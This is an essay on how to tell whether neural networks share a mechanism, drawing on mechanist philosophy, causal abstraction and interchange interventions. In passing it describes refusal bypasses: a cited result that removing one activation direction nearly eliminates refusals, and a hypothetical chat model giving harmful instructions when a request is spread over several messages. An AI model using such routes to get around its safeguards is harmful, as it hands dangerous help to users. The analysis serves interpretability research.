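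Several mechanists accept more than one legitimate way to sort mechanisms. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Craver argued that convention plays a partial but unavoidable role in deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. In *Varieties of Mechanisms* (2018), Glennan and Illari sort mechanisms by their phenomena, parts and activities, organization, and origins. Sorting by phenomenon would group A with a network that stores every sum in a table, since both add correctly. Sorting by the pattern of connections would group A with C. Sorting by origin could group A, B and C together if the same training procedure had produced them from different starting values.

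*Mechanisms, Models, and Kinds* defends the related view that two things belong to the same kind to the extent that one model can represent both. Many models can represent the same thing, so each thing belongs to many kinds. On this view, the similarities are real, but kinds do not exist apart from the things that belong to them.

### Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons

The pluralists are concerned with how much detail to include. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists also lack a principled way to divide a system into parts. She claims that for any phenomenon, an "enormous range of models" will meet their basic conditions, but only a few of these models are good explanations.

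She takes the example of a neuron that releases neurotransmitters when other neurotransmitters reach it. The textbook explanation is that channels open, ions flow in, and a wave of electrical change travels along the cell. But we could also divide the neuron into four chunks from end to end and say that neurotransmitters change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases its own neurotransmitters. This account is true and causal, yet nobody would accept it as an explanation.

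Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons pass the tests that Craver and others have proposed for real components. Scientists can detect a quarter-neuron's properties with several kinds of instrument, manipulate it to affect other things, and find it in healthy cells. Quarter-neurons even pass the test of mutual manipulability, because stimulating the neuron changes each quarter and interfering with a quarter changes what the neuron does.

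She thinks a requirement of stability is more promising, but it also fails. If a component needs only some stable properties, quarter-neurons qualify. If components must be the parts with the most stable properties, only the basic constituents of physics qualify, and biologists rarely explain anything in terms of those. A compromise would require a part's relevant properties to be stable under the conditions where the mechanism's overall behavior is stable. Quarter-neurons still qualify, and the compromise uses the behavior to set the range of conditions, so a developer with an untested input doesn't know whether that input falls within the range.

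Woodward's conditions don't clearly exclude quarter-neurons either. Damage to one quarter need not change how the others respond to their inputs, and he offers his conditions only as necessary ones. Franklin-Hall concludes only that the mechanists' account is unfinished, not that they are wrong to look for causal explanations.

Her objection is about what makes a good explanation, and prediction gives us another reason to prefer some divisions over others. Suppose we cut network A into four blocks of layers. We could say only that each block's state affects the next, but this is also true of B and C and is compatible with any answer to 46 + 34. Or we could list which state of each block leads to which state of the next. But if every pair of numbers puts the first block into a different state, the list needs 10,000 entries for that block alone, and compiling it would take as much work as running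 the network on every pair. Dividing A into columns leaves only 300 cases to work out, because the same digits recur in many sums.

This reply favors divisions that support simple generalizations, but a real network may have no such divisions. The developer also can't use simplicity to determine which network she has, because "carry at 11" is as simple a rule as "carry at 10" and fits her original tests equally well.

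### Does the choice of description bring the circle back?

Many descriptions are available, so the developer needs a reason to prefer one that distinguishes A from C. The obvious reason is that A and C give different answers to 46 + 34, but if she relies on that, she seems to be sorting mechanisms by behavior again.

Francken and colleagues find the same circularity in neuroscience. Researchers hope to learn whether two tasks use the same mental capacity by checking whether the tasks engage the same brain mechanism. Two mechanisms count as the same if they have no relevant differences, and a difference is relevant if it matters to the phenomenon under study. Researchers therefore need an idea of the capacity before they can compare the mechanisms.

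Whether this is a problem for the developer depends on how she uses behavior to choose her description. If she calls two runs the same mechanism whenever both answers are correct, she will group A with C after seeing 47 + 38 and separate them after seeing 46 + 34, so she won't be able to predict anything from her judgments.

But she could decide beforehand that she cares about correct sums, and then work out which differences in organization could affect them. Without seeing any network's answer to 46 + 34, she can calculate that a threshold of 11 gives 70 and a threshold of 10 gives 80, so her description has to include the threshold. Her interest in correct sums determines which question she asks about the carry part, but not what she will find there.

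This is essentially the pluralist's answer. Francken and colleagues accept that scientists may sort mechanisms differently for different purposes, but insist that a legitimate kind has to respect the causal structure of the world. People's interests may determine which phenomena they study and, on some views, what a part is for. But once the developer asks whether A carries at 10, the answer doesn't depend on her interests. Her way of sorting mechanisms need not be the only correct one, but it has to be detailed enough to imply the behavior she cares about, and she has to settle on it before she sees the new output.

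Francken and colleagues also argue that the circle in neuroscience need not be vicious, because researchers can settle a question about mechanisms with different tasks from the ones that raised it. They describe two accounts of how expectations help the brain interpret unclear images, either by suppressing the signals that match the expectations or by sharpening those signals. The accounts came from studies that used different kinds of image. A third study used another kind of image, along with sounds that indicated what to expect, and its results favored sharpening.

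The developer can do something similar by running her network on 16 + 24, where the units also sum to 10. She would expect 40 from A and 30 from B or C. If the units column works the same way whatever the tens digits are, she can learn from this one test whether the network carries in all 100 sums whose units digits are 6 and 4, in that order, including 46 + 34. Without that assumption about the network's organization, she would learn about only one sum.

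*How to build a cognitive ontology* (Francken, 2025) proposes a more direct solution: starting with tasks and looking for the best way to systematize behavior. This may suit neuroscientists who can keep running new tasks, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know about behavior nobody has observed.

Choosing a description in advance is also risky because the developer can include only the differences she thinks of. For example, someone describing how Hubinger and colleagues' model turns programming requests into code might not think to mention the year in the prompt.

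## How can sameness of mechanism be tested inside a network?

The developer can test her description of how a network adds by swapping intermediate results between two runs. If some part of the network holds the carry, copying that part's activation from one sum into another should make the network use the first sum's carry in the second. Researchers have built on this idea to define when a network implements an algorithm, and to compare networks that behave alike.

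### Exchanging a partial result

An interchange intervention is activation patching in which the researcher first uses a proposed algorithm to predict what the output will be after patching. The researcher then copies activations from a run on one input (the donor) into a run on another (the base).

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three digits. Suppose the network adds the first two digits, stores their sum at a certain location, and then adds the third. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On the donor input (4, 5, 6), the partial sum is 9. If the hypothesis is right, copying the activation at that location from the donor run into the base run should change the output to 9 + 3, or 12.

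An output of 12 would also be consistent with the location holding the sum of the last two digits, since 1 + 11 is 12. Using (4, 5, 9) as the donor distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the first still predicts 12 but the second predicts 15. Geiger and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to agree for every choice of base and donor, which makes a million pairs when each digit runs from 0 to 9.

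They contrast this with probing, in which a researcher trains a classifier to read information from activations. A probe might find the third digit at the location even if the network doesn't use it there. An exchange can rule out such a use. If the network doesn't use the third digit there, taking the activation from (1, 2, 9) should leave the output at 6.

The developer could use the same technique to distinguish network A, which carries at 10, from network C, which carries at 11. She runs each network on 46 + 34 just far enough to record the carry signal from the units column, then inserts that signal into a run on 12 + 34. A's answer changes from 46 to 56, while C's stays at 46. She still relies on behavior, because she has to read the answer to the altered 12 + 34, but she learns how the networks differ without seeing either one's answer to 46 + 34.

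### When does a network implement an algorithm?

The theory behind these experiments is called causal abstraction. It requires an alignment, which matches each variable in the algorithm with some of the network's activations and supplies a rule, τ, for translating their values. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, say that an algorithm A abstracts a network N under an alignment if, for every input x and every way of setting some activations I to values i,

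τ(N run on x with I set to i) = A run on τ(x) with τ(I set to i)

An algorithm abstracts a network if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Researchers usually test a sample of these interventions and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this accuracy to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. On this approach, two networks have the same mechanism, at the algorithm's level of detail, if the same algorithm abstracts both.

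The result depends on the alignment. In one example from the 2023 paper, a network with two hidden neurons computes "and". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its output is positive only if both inputs are 1. A natural alignment matches the first neuron with the first input and the second neuron with the second. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the donor is (1, 1). Copying the first neuron's activation from the donor run into the base run should make the output positive, because both inputs would then count as true, but the output is about −0.26. The algorithm fails the test under this alignment even though the network answers all four possible inputs correctly.

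The test fails because the network's weights rotate the pair of input values by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes the two inputs. If the researcher rotates the activations back before the exchange and forward again afterwards, the output is about 0.08, which counts as true, and every other exchange also works.

Geiger and colleagues search for such rotations automatically in larger networks. One network takes two pairs of items and decides whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. They found a rotation that gave 100 percent accuracy, with the two comparisons as intermediate results. They also reached 100 percent with a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, using a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But further analysis showed that the activations stored only the identities of the two words, so the perfect score did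 not establish that the model had computed the relation between them by that point.

### A mapping can do the network's work

If an alignment may include a rotation, it could also include more complicated transformations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the transformation is unrestricted, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. These assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it.

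A sufficiently flexible transformation can identify the network's input from its activations, compute the algorithm's variable, and put the network into a state that produces the required output. The researcher would then have found the algorithm in the transformation rather than in the network.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues took untrained language models with random parameters, which could not identify indirect objects. With a flexible enough transformation, they reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy for an algorithm that identifies indirect objects. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

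Their definition of abstraction already requires the network and the algorithm to give the same ordinary outputs. If transformations are unlimited, the test adds nothing to this requirement, so two networks have the same mechanism whenever they behave the same way. The claim that networks with the same mechanism behave the same way would again be true by definition.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear transformations, such as rotations. This assumes that networks encode information linearly, but there is evidence that some concepts are encoded in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a better match. They found that the transformation needed for a perfect match becomes simpler as a model trains. A match through a simple transformation is therefore better evidence that the network itself performs the computation,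 though researchers still have to decide what counts as simple.

### Several algorithms can fit one network

Even with simple alignments, the test may not identify a single algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for the first input without the second and the second input without the first.

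Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on one network, and both matched perfectly, each in several places. When they started from circuits instead, they found many different circuits that each computed the function without error, and a single circuit had several consistent interpretations. They count two explanations as incompatible if both address the same behavior at the same level of simplification but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different places.

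A task with two true-or-false inputs has only four possible combinations of values, and so only 16 pairings of base and donor. A richer task would give researchers more chances to eliminate rival algorithms. But they can't list every rival in a large network, so a perfect match for one algorithm does not show that a different one would have failed.

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique, since it might be enough that it lets people predict or control the network. The developer could accept several explanations if they all implied the same answer to her new sum. The two ways of computing "exclusive or" give the same output for every possible input, so choosing between them would not change any prediction. "Carry at 10" and "carry at 11" give different answers to 46 + 34, so she would need to rule one out.

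### Same accuracy, different circuits

A researcher can also ask a narrower question that doesn't require a complete algorithm, such as how many components carry a particular piece of information. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses interchange interventions to answer this question and identifies when a finite number of experiments is enough.

He and colleagues begin with two small systems that behave identically when the delay between input and output is two steps. The first is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another. Each of its four units reads the other three and fires if an odd number of them are active. The second is a feed-forward chain, in which each unit after the first copies the one before it. All the units sometimes make errors. The experimenter sets the first unit as the input and reads an output two steps later. In the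 recurrent network, the starting state of every other unit affects the output by two routes that cancel out, so only the input matters. With the error rates they chose, the output matches the input 57.8 percent of the time in both systems.

No number of these trials can distinguish the two systems. Recording one unit midway through the process gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right system after about 17 trials. The experimenter could also tell them apart by their behavior if she waited one step or three instead of two. But He and colleagues prove that for any recurrent network of this general kind and any delay, some feed-forward network behaves identically at that delay.

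They then trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to output whether the number of 1s so far in a six-bit string is odd or even. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. To find the units that carry this information, they exchanged activations between two strings at the halfway point. For example, the base string might begin 110 and the donor 100, with both continuing 010. The base string then contains three 1s and the donor two. If the exchanged units carry the information, the network should now output "even" instead of "odd" for the base string.

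He and colleagues define a network's circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set whose exchange succeeds at a rate above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, ten of the networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a circuit size of three, and one had a circuit size of four.

They found similar differences among language models that identify indirect objects. They compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random seeds. All six were at least 98.9 percent accurate. The table gives the success rates for exchanging attention heads at the last token, using the 14 most influential heads in each model.

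| Model | Best set of up to two heads | Best set of up to three heads | Heads needed at 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

Some of these counts are sensitive to the exact threshold. At 0.91 instead of 0.9, GPT-2 small would need four heads, and two of the seed models would need three. GPT-2 small's best pair scores 0.466, while the other models' best pairs all score above 0.9, and this gap is better evidence that the models are organized differently.

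A different number of heads need not mean a different algorithm, since one model might spread over three heads what another does with two. Conversely, networks A and C have the same number of parts but carry at different thresholds. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies by input. If something similar happens during an exchange, the success rate depends partly on how the rest of the model reacts. The paper by He and colleagues shows that equal accuracy doesn't determine the circuit, which is a weaker conclusion than its title suggests.

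Their measure also refers to a task. An exchange succeeds if the model gives the answer that the donor input calls for, and that answer depends on whether the task is to count 1s or to find an indirect object. Glennan's law therefore still applies, because the heads are identified as those that carry the information for a particular behavior. But the behavior doesn't determine how many such heads there are, since equally accurate models need different numbers of them.

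### How many experiments are enough?

He and colleagues could calculate these success rates exactly because they tried every combination in a limited set of inputs. Researchers usually have to rely on a sample, which can mislead them. In the six language models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, estimates from 100 prompts still supported it 38 percent of the time.

He and colleagues therefore ask when a finite series of experiments can certify a claim, meaning establish it with at most a chosen probability α of error. Their condition depends on the quantity

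D* = max over w of [min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))]

Here θ is the network's actual mechanism, and θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false or is arbitrarily close to one that would. Each a is a kind of experiment, such as exchanging a particular set of heads, and wₐ is the proportion of trials devoted to it. Pₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of that experiment's results if the mechanism is θ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence an average trial provides against θ′ when θ is true, and is zero if the two mechanisms give the same probabilities. The formula gives the mix of experiments that is best at ruling out the rival mechanism that is hardest to rule out.

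Experiments can certify the claim only if D* is greater than zero, and the average number of trials must be at least ln(1/α)/D*.

Take the claim that two heads are enough at a threshold of 0.9 in the model labelled seed 81, whose best pair succeeds 97.5 percent of the time. In the closest case where the claim is false, that pair succeeds exactly 90 percent of the time, so

D* = 0.975 ln(0.975/0.9) + 0.025 ln(0.025/0.1) ≈ 0.043

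With a 5 percent chance of error, this requires at least about 70 trials. For the claim that three heads are enough in GPT-2 small, where the success rate is only 90.5 percent, D* is about 0.00014 and the minimum is roughly 21,000 trials. In practice, He and colleagues needed a median of 391 trials for the first claim and 93,916 for the second.

When D* is zero, more data cannot help. D* is zero for the two small systems if the experimenter only sets the input and reads the output after two steps. It is also zero for the developer if she tests only sums without carries, because A and B give identical answers on those sums. To certify that her network carries, she needs an experiment whose results depend on carrying, such as an exchange with a donor that needs a carry.

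He and colleagues also tested seven instruction-tuned language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They recorded each claim and its expected cost in advance, and certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9 percent accuracy, but the middle-sized one needed exactly two heads and the other two needed exactly three. The researchers also certified that each of five models refused less than 10 percent of harmful requests once a single direction was removed from its activations. The models refused 65 to 91 percent of these requests before the removal and at most 1.4 percent after it.

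These guarantees cover only the population of prompts that the researchers sampled. For the GPT-2 models, that population consisted of 12 sentence templates filled with 149 names. Rai and colleagues found that circuits often fail to transfer when the wording changes, so a guarantee for one set of templates doesn't extend to a new set.

### Comparing networks without describing them

Every test so far requires a hypothesis about what a network computes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare two networks without such a hypothesis. They start from the principle that two interpretations, meaning descriptions of the algorithm a network follows, are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. Any network that fits one interpretation then also fits the other.

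Nobody can list every implementation, so they generate some from the networks themselves:

1. For each network, find components that make no difference to its behavior on the task, and alter them to produce variants. The variants should share the original's interpretation.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are more like those of one of its own variants or those of the second network. Two sets of activations are alike if a linear transformation can turn each into a good approximation of the other.
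3. Do the same for the second network, and repeat both comparisons many times.

If the networks share an interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. Sun and Toneva turn this into a score, 1 − |s/n − 1|, where n is the number of rounds and s is how many of the 2n comparisons find a network closer to its own variant. The score is 1 if half the comparisons do and 0 if all of them do.

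They first tested the method on a task where they knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for repeated numbers, and produced 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96 percent accurate. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one non-sorting model averaged 0.01. The method could therefore detect differences that accuracy would not reveal and measure how large they were.

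Next they compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

The third experiment shows that the scores are hard to interpret on their own. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. As they expected, the score was higher for predicting closing brackets and the punctuation that ends a sentence, which depend heavily on grammar. But the score for all words together was 0.48, higher than the average score between two sorting algorithms for the same task. A score of about 0.45 could therefore mean quite different things in different experiments.

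Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how far apart two interpretations can be, given how similar the networks' activations are. They assume, among other things, that small changes to a circuit cause proportionately small changes in the activations they compare, and that those activations reveal the components that matter. The upper limit is

κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

The terms κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much implementations of each interpretation can vary, d is the difference between the networks' activations, and ω, δ₁ and δ₂ are approximation errors. Δ limits how much the networks' outputs differ on the task. If an interpretation's implementations vary widely, the upper limit is so loose that similar activations guarantee little. There is also a proven lower limit, so sufficiently different activations show that the interpretations differ.

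Behavior appears in this method's limit as Δ, and researchers also use it to decide which components they may alter. That decision also fixes the level of detail at which they compare the networks. Sun and Toneva prove that researchers must specify this level. If any level is allowed, each network can be treated as a single step from input to output, and all networks with the same outputs on the task count as equivalent. Sutter and colleagues' unlimited transformations had the same effect.

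The choice of components can also decide the comparison between A and B in advance. A's carry part makes no difference on the developer's original 3,025 pairs, so she could remove it to produce a variant of A. That variant is B, so B would count under the method as another implementation of A's interpretation before she compared any activations. If she included sums with carries, she would have to leave the carry part intact, and the comparison could then distinguish the two networks. But A and B would already give different answers to those sums, and Sun and Toneva regard it as trivial that networks with very different outputs have different interpretations.

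## What if a mechanism's function depends on who is asking?

A researcher has to say what a task is before she can decide which components matter to it. Philosophers discuss such choices in terms of function, meaning what a part or a whole mechanism is for. If a network's mechanisms have functions of their own, the developer in the addition example could discover which phenomenon to use when she compares them. If functions depend on the investigator's interests, she has to choose, and two investigators could disagree about whether the same mechanism is at work on a new input without either being wrong.

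### Functions as contributions to a capacity

Many new mechanists rely on an account of function from Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*. He observed that scientists often explain what a system can do by breaking its capacity down into simpler capacities of its parts. The function of a part is the capacity that such an explanation mentions. More exactly, a part x of a system s has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of how s does G, if two things are true:

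1. x can do F in s.
2. The analysis adequately explains how s can do G, partly by appealing to x's capacity to do F.

A worker on an assembly line can do many things, but her function is the task that helps explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, a task may be her function for one product but irrelevant to another.

For Cummins, an analysis is more interesting when the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, and when the parts are organized in a complex way. Explaining the noise of the whole circulatory system by the noises of its parts does badly on all three criteria. But analyses meet these criteria to varying degrees, and we can't use them to choose between two good analyses of the same network.

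Craver, in *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy* (2001), combined this account with the new mechanists' ideas about organization. In a 2013 chapter he defended perspectivalism about function, the view that investigators' interests select the phenomenon and causal facts then settle which parts contribute to it. Coelho Mollo, in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, illustrates this with a laptop. Someone explaining how it computes will divide it into transistors and memory, while someone explaining how it sheds heat will divide it into power sources and fans. Both divisions capture real causes, and once the question is fixed, only one or a few explanations are acceptable. But on Craver's view, there is no further fact about what the laptop's parts are really for.

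### One model, two phenomena

The developers of a hypothetical chat model test it on plainly worded harmful requests, and each time it replies "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and gives no help. One researcher describes the phenomenon as declining harmful requests, by which she means giving no harmful help. Another describes it as producing refusal phrases. Every test result fits both descriptions.

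Suppose that four parts of the model matter here:

- The harm part becomes active when a request is harmful.
- The access part becomes active when a request needs something the model can't reach, such as a locked file.
- The phrase part writes the apology when it receives a signal from either of these.
- The withholding part keeps harmful instructions out of the answer when it receives a signal from the harm part.

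If the first researcher removes the phrase part, the model stops apologizing but still gives no help, so her mechanism consists of the harm part and the withholding part. If the second researcher removes the withholding part, the model still apologizes but then gives harmful instructions. The second researcher's mechanism consists of the harm part and the phrase part, plus the access part if she wants to explain every apology and not only those in the test.

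The table shows what each researcher could predict for three new inputs from the claim that her mechanism is at work.

| New input | Parts at work | Declining harmful requests | Producing refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless request to open a locked file | Access, phrase | No prediction | The model apologizes |
| A harmful request that demands a bare table as the reply | Harm, withholding | The model gives no harmful help | No prediction |
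| A harmful request spread over several messages | Harm, phrase | No prediction | The model apologizes |

For the last input, the second researcher is right that her mechanism is active and that the model will apologize, but the model then gives the harmful instructions. If she had reported only that "the refusal mechanism" was active, her colleague might have taken this to mean that the model would respond safely.

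Neither researcher is wrong about any causal fact, and each could check the other's claims. Their interests determine which column of the table they read, but not what the column contains. So perspectivalism doesn't by itself make the same-mechanism argument circular. It does imply that studying the network alone can't establish which phenomenon a safety argument should concern, because that depends on what people want to prevent.

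### Are levels a matter of perspective too?

Craver also holds that mechanisms form real hierarchies, in which the parts of one mechanism are themselves mechanisms with smaller parts. Dewhurst and Isaac, in *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, argue that he can't consistently hold both views. To say what a component does, an investigator must pick out some causes as its inputs and some effects as its outputs. Craver and Bechtel say that causes operate only within a level, so the things that interact in an explanation must be on the same level. If the investigator's interests determine which interactions count, they also determine which things are on the same level.

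Dewhurst and Isaac argue that there are too many ways to divide a system into parts for us to do so before asking what any part does. Without some idea of what a grandfather clock is for, we could divide it into left and right halves as easily as into gears and weights. Franklin-Hall makes a similar point with her quarter-neurons.

Their example of conflicting levels comes from neuroscience. In synaptic firing, one neuron releases chemicals that affect the next, so the two neurons interact and share a level. In ephaptic coupling, the electromagnetic field of a group of neurons changes the firing of a single neuron. The group's activity makes up the field, so the field is on a higher level than the neurons in the group. But the field interacts with the single neuron, so those two share a level. Suppose the field affects the first neuron of a synapse and the second neuron belongs to the group.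 The two neurons are then on the same level when we explain synaptic firing and on different levels when we explain ephaptic coupling.

The effect is real, though neuroscientists disagree about its importance in healthy brains. Dewhurst and Isaac describe a 2019 study by Chiang and colleagues, who cut through hippocampal tissue to rule out synaptic signals and found that slow waves of activity still spread across the cut. A computer model showed how the electric field could explain this. Someone who thinks functions come from natural selection could say that only synaptic firing has the function of passing signals, and that only its levels are real. A perspectivalist can't say this, because on her view no function is more proper than another.

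She can still be a realist about a good deal. Dewhurst and Isaac make clear what she has to give up by stating the hierarchy as a formal constraint. Let Fₓ be the family of x, which contains everything that x is a component of and everything that is a component of x, through any number of steps. Let [x] be its peer group, which contains everything that a chain of interactions connects to x. Realism about levels requires that, within a small region,

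for every x, Fₓ ∩ [x] = ∅

The rule is that nothing can be both a component of a thing and connected to it as a peer. The second neuron breaks this rule, because it is a component of the field and also connects to the field through the first neuron. A perspectivalist can drop the rule and still hold that the neurons, the field, the interactions and the part–whole relations are all real. Dewhurst and Isaac disagree about whether to accept perspectivalism on these terms. One of them does, while the other would rather look for an objective account of function.

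Transformers have a similar structure, because earlier attention heads add to a token's list and a later head reads it. If we trace a route from one earlier head to the later one, the two heads are on the same level. If we instead describe the later head as responding to the list, it is on the same level as the list, and the earlier head is one level below because its contribution is part of the list. Both descriptions imply the same output for every prompt. The same-mechanism argument depends on what affects what, so it is no weaker if levels depend on perspective.

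### Functions that don't depend on the investigator

In *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, Garson (2013) thinks that perspectivalism allows too many mechanisms. In the sense he defends, something is a mechanism for an activity, or part of one, only if that activity is its function, and researchers' interests don't determine its function. A dolphin's fin can catch in a net, but it isn't a mechanism for getting caught. Heart disease has no mechanism either, because it happens when the mechanism for circulating blood breaks down. Craver, by contrast, accepts mechanisms for diseases, since a research community can choose a disease as its phenomenon.

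Here, Garson allows accounts of function that appeal to selection, design, or current contributions to fitness, though elsewhere he takes the stricter view that functions depend on history.

His practical argument is that bodies can fail in many more ways than they can work, so it is simpler to describe the few working mechanisms and treat diseases as disruptions of them. Anencephaly, a fatal malformation of the brain, occurs when the embryo's neural tube fails to close at the front end. A researcher who thinks of this as a broken mechanism will naturally ask what happens when the tube fails to close at the other end, which could lead her to an explanation of spina bifida. Similarly, an interpretability researcher could ask in how many ways a prompt might disrupt the part of the chat model that withholds harmful instructions, instead of looking for a separate mechanism behind each trick that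 gets them out.

Garson's view also changes the same-mechanism argument. He points out that a thing can be a mechanism for something it can't do. For example, a toilet with a corroded plug is still a mechanism for disposing of waste. On this view, a network could contain a mechanism for addition and still add incorrectly, so it isn't true by definition that the same mechanism produces the same behavior. But the developer then needs another premise, that the mechanism won't malfunction on the new input. If her only evidence for that premise is that the answer comes out right, her argument is circular again.

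Garson doubts that Cummins can account for broken parts, because Cummins defines a part's function as something it can do. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* argues that accounts of this kind do allow for dysfunction. Garson also cites how scientists talk. Pest toxicologists want to kill pests, so perspectivalism would let them describe an insect's body as a mechanism for absorbing poison. In practice, they describe poisons as disrupting the insect's normal functions.

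*Teleological Functions* (2021) promotes a third account, in which a part's function is its contribution to a goal. In Maley and Piccinini's version, the goals are objective, such as an organism's survival. It is hard to say what the corresponding goals of a language model would be.

### Does training give a network's parts functions?

Language models have no evolutionary history, but training might take its place. Dewhurst and Isaac report that Garson's 2017 theory of function covers many selective processes besides evolution, including learning, the pruning of brain connections, and technological design.

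In one respect, a part's effects explain its presence better in a trained network than in an evolved organism. Freshwater protozoans have a small sac that expels excess water. Cummins argued that the sac's usefulness can't explain why a protozoan has one, because mutations arise whether or not they are useful. Natural selection, he wrote, "cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". In training, a program measures how a small change to each parameter would affect the network's error, then changes the parameter to reduce it. This alters the plan itself, so a part's effects help to explain why this particular network has it.

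If training counts as selection, a part's function depends on the training data. Suppose the developer trained network A only on her original 3,025 pairs, and the carry part arose by luck. The part never affected the training error, so training did not select it for anything, and it would have no function even though it determines A's answer to 47 + 38.

The column adders would have functions, but it isn't clear which ones. "Adding the two numbers" and "writing the last digit of each column's sum" describe the same outputs on every training pair, so training favored both equally. Philosophers of biology have a similar problem with frogs, which snap at small dark moving things. In the past these were mostly flies, and there is disagreement about whether snapping is for catching flies or for catching small dark things.

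Including carries in the training data would remove this ambiguity, but the developer still wouldn't know what the network does. A selection theorist could then say that a carry part has the function of passing a 1 whenever a column's sum reaches 10. But the same data could also produce network C, which carries only when the sum reaches 11, if training stopped too early. C's carry part would have the same function as A's but would fail to perform it on 46 + 34, where the ones column sums to 10.

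Designers' intentions can cover inputs outside the training data. Coelho Mollo notes that the functions of artefacts may depend partly on what designers and users intend, and that these functions are still objective because there are facts about people's intentions. If the developer wants her network to add all 10,000 pairs correctly, then 85 is the right answer to 47 + 38 whatever the training data contained. But 85 is also the right answer for network B, which gives 75, so her intention sets a standard for the network but is not evidence that the network meets it.

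What a developer intends can also differ from what training rewards. A company might intend its chat model to decline harmful requests but reward any answer that starts with an apology. The intention would then support the first researcher's description, while the training would support the second's.

### Is computation in the eye of the beholder?

Interpretability researchers often describe mechanisms as computations, and some philosophers are perspectivalists about computation as well. Dewhurst, for example, holds that a physical system has the function of computing only in relation to an explanation that treats it as computing something. Coelho Mollo argues against this and prefers the view that computers are mechanisms that objectively have the function of computing.

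He distinguishes thin perspectives from thick ones. A thin perspective needs only one person's interest. For example, someone could treat a lamp as computing a function whose output equals its input, just to illustrate a point. If a thin perspective is enough for a system to count as computing, almost everything computes. Mistakes also become trivial, because anyone can assign a system a function that it fails to perform. A thick perspective includes the theories, methods and standards of a scientific community, so it avoids both problems.

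However, Coelho Mollo thinks thick perspectives lead to a dilemma. Suppose that computational explanations describe facts that hold regardless of anyone's perspective. If these facts are purely causal, perspectivalism becomes an older causal theory that can't distinguish correct computation from incorrect. If they include objective functions, perspectivalism becomes the view he prefers.

If the explanations don't describe such facts, perspectivalists have to say why the explanations are so useful for prediction and control. They also have to rule out the hypothesis that thinking is a kind of computation, because on their view someone would have to think before anything could compute. Coelho Mollo accepts that these arguments aren't decisive, and they are weaker if there are no objective functions.

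A purely causal theory would be good enough for the developer. She can predict from network B's causal organization alone that it will output 75 for 47 + 38. To decide whether B has miscalculated the sum or correctly added the columns without carrying, she also needs to know what B ought to do, and she can take that standard from whoever wrote the specification.

### Revising the phenomenon and the mechanism together

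Whichever account of function is right, investigators can start with the wrong phenomenon and misunderstand a mechanism's parts as a result. Dewhurst and Isaac give the example of Galen, who thought that the heart moved clean blood past blood carrying waste, and therefore took its central wall for a filter. William Harvey compared the heart to a pump and could then identify what its muscles do.

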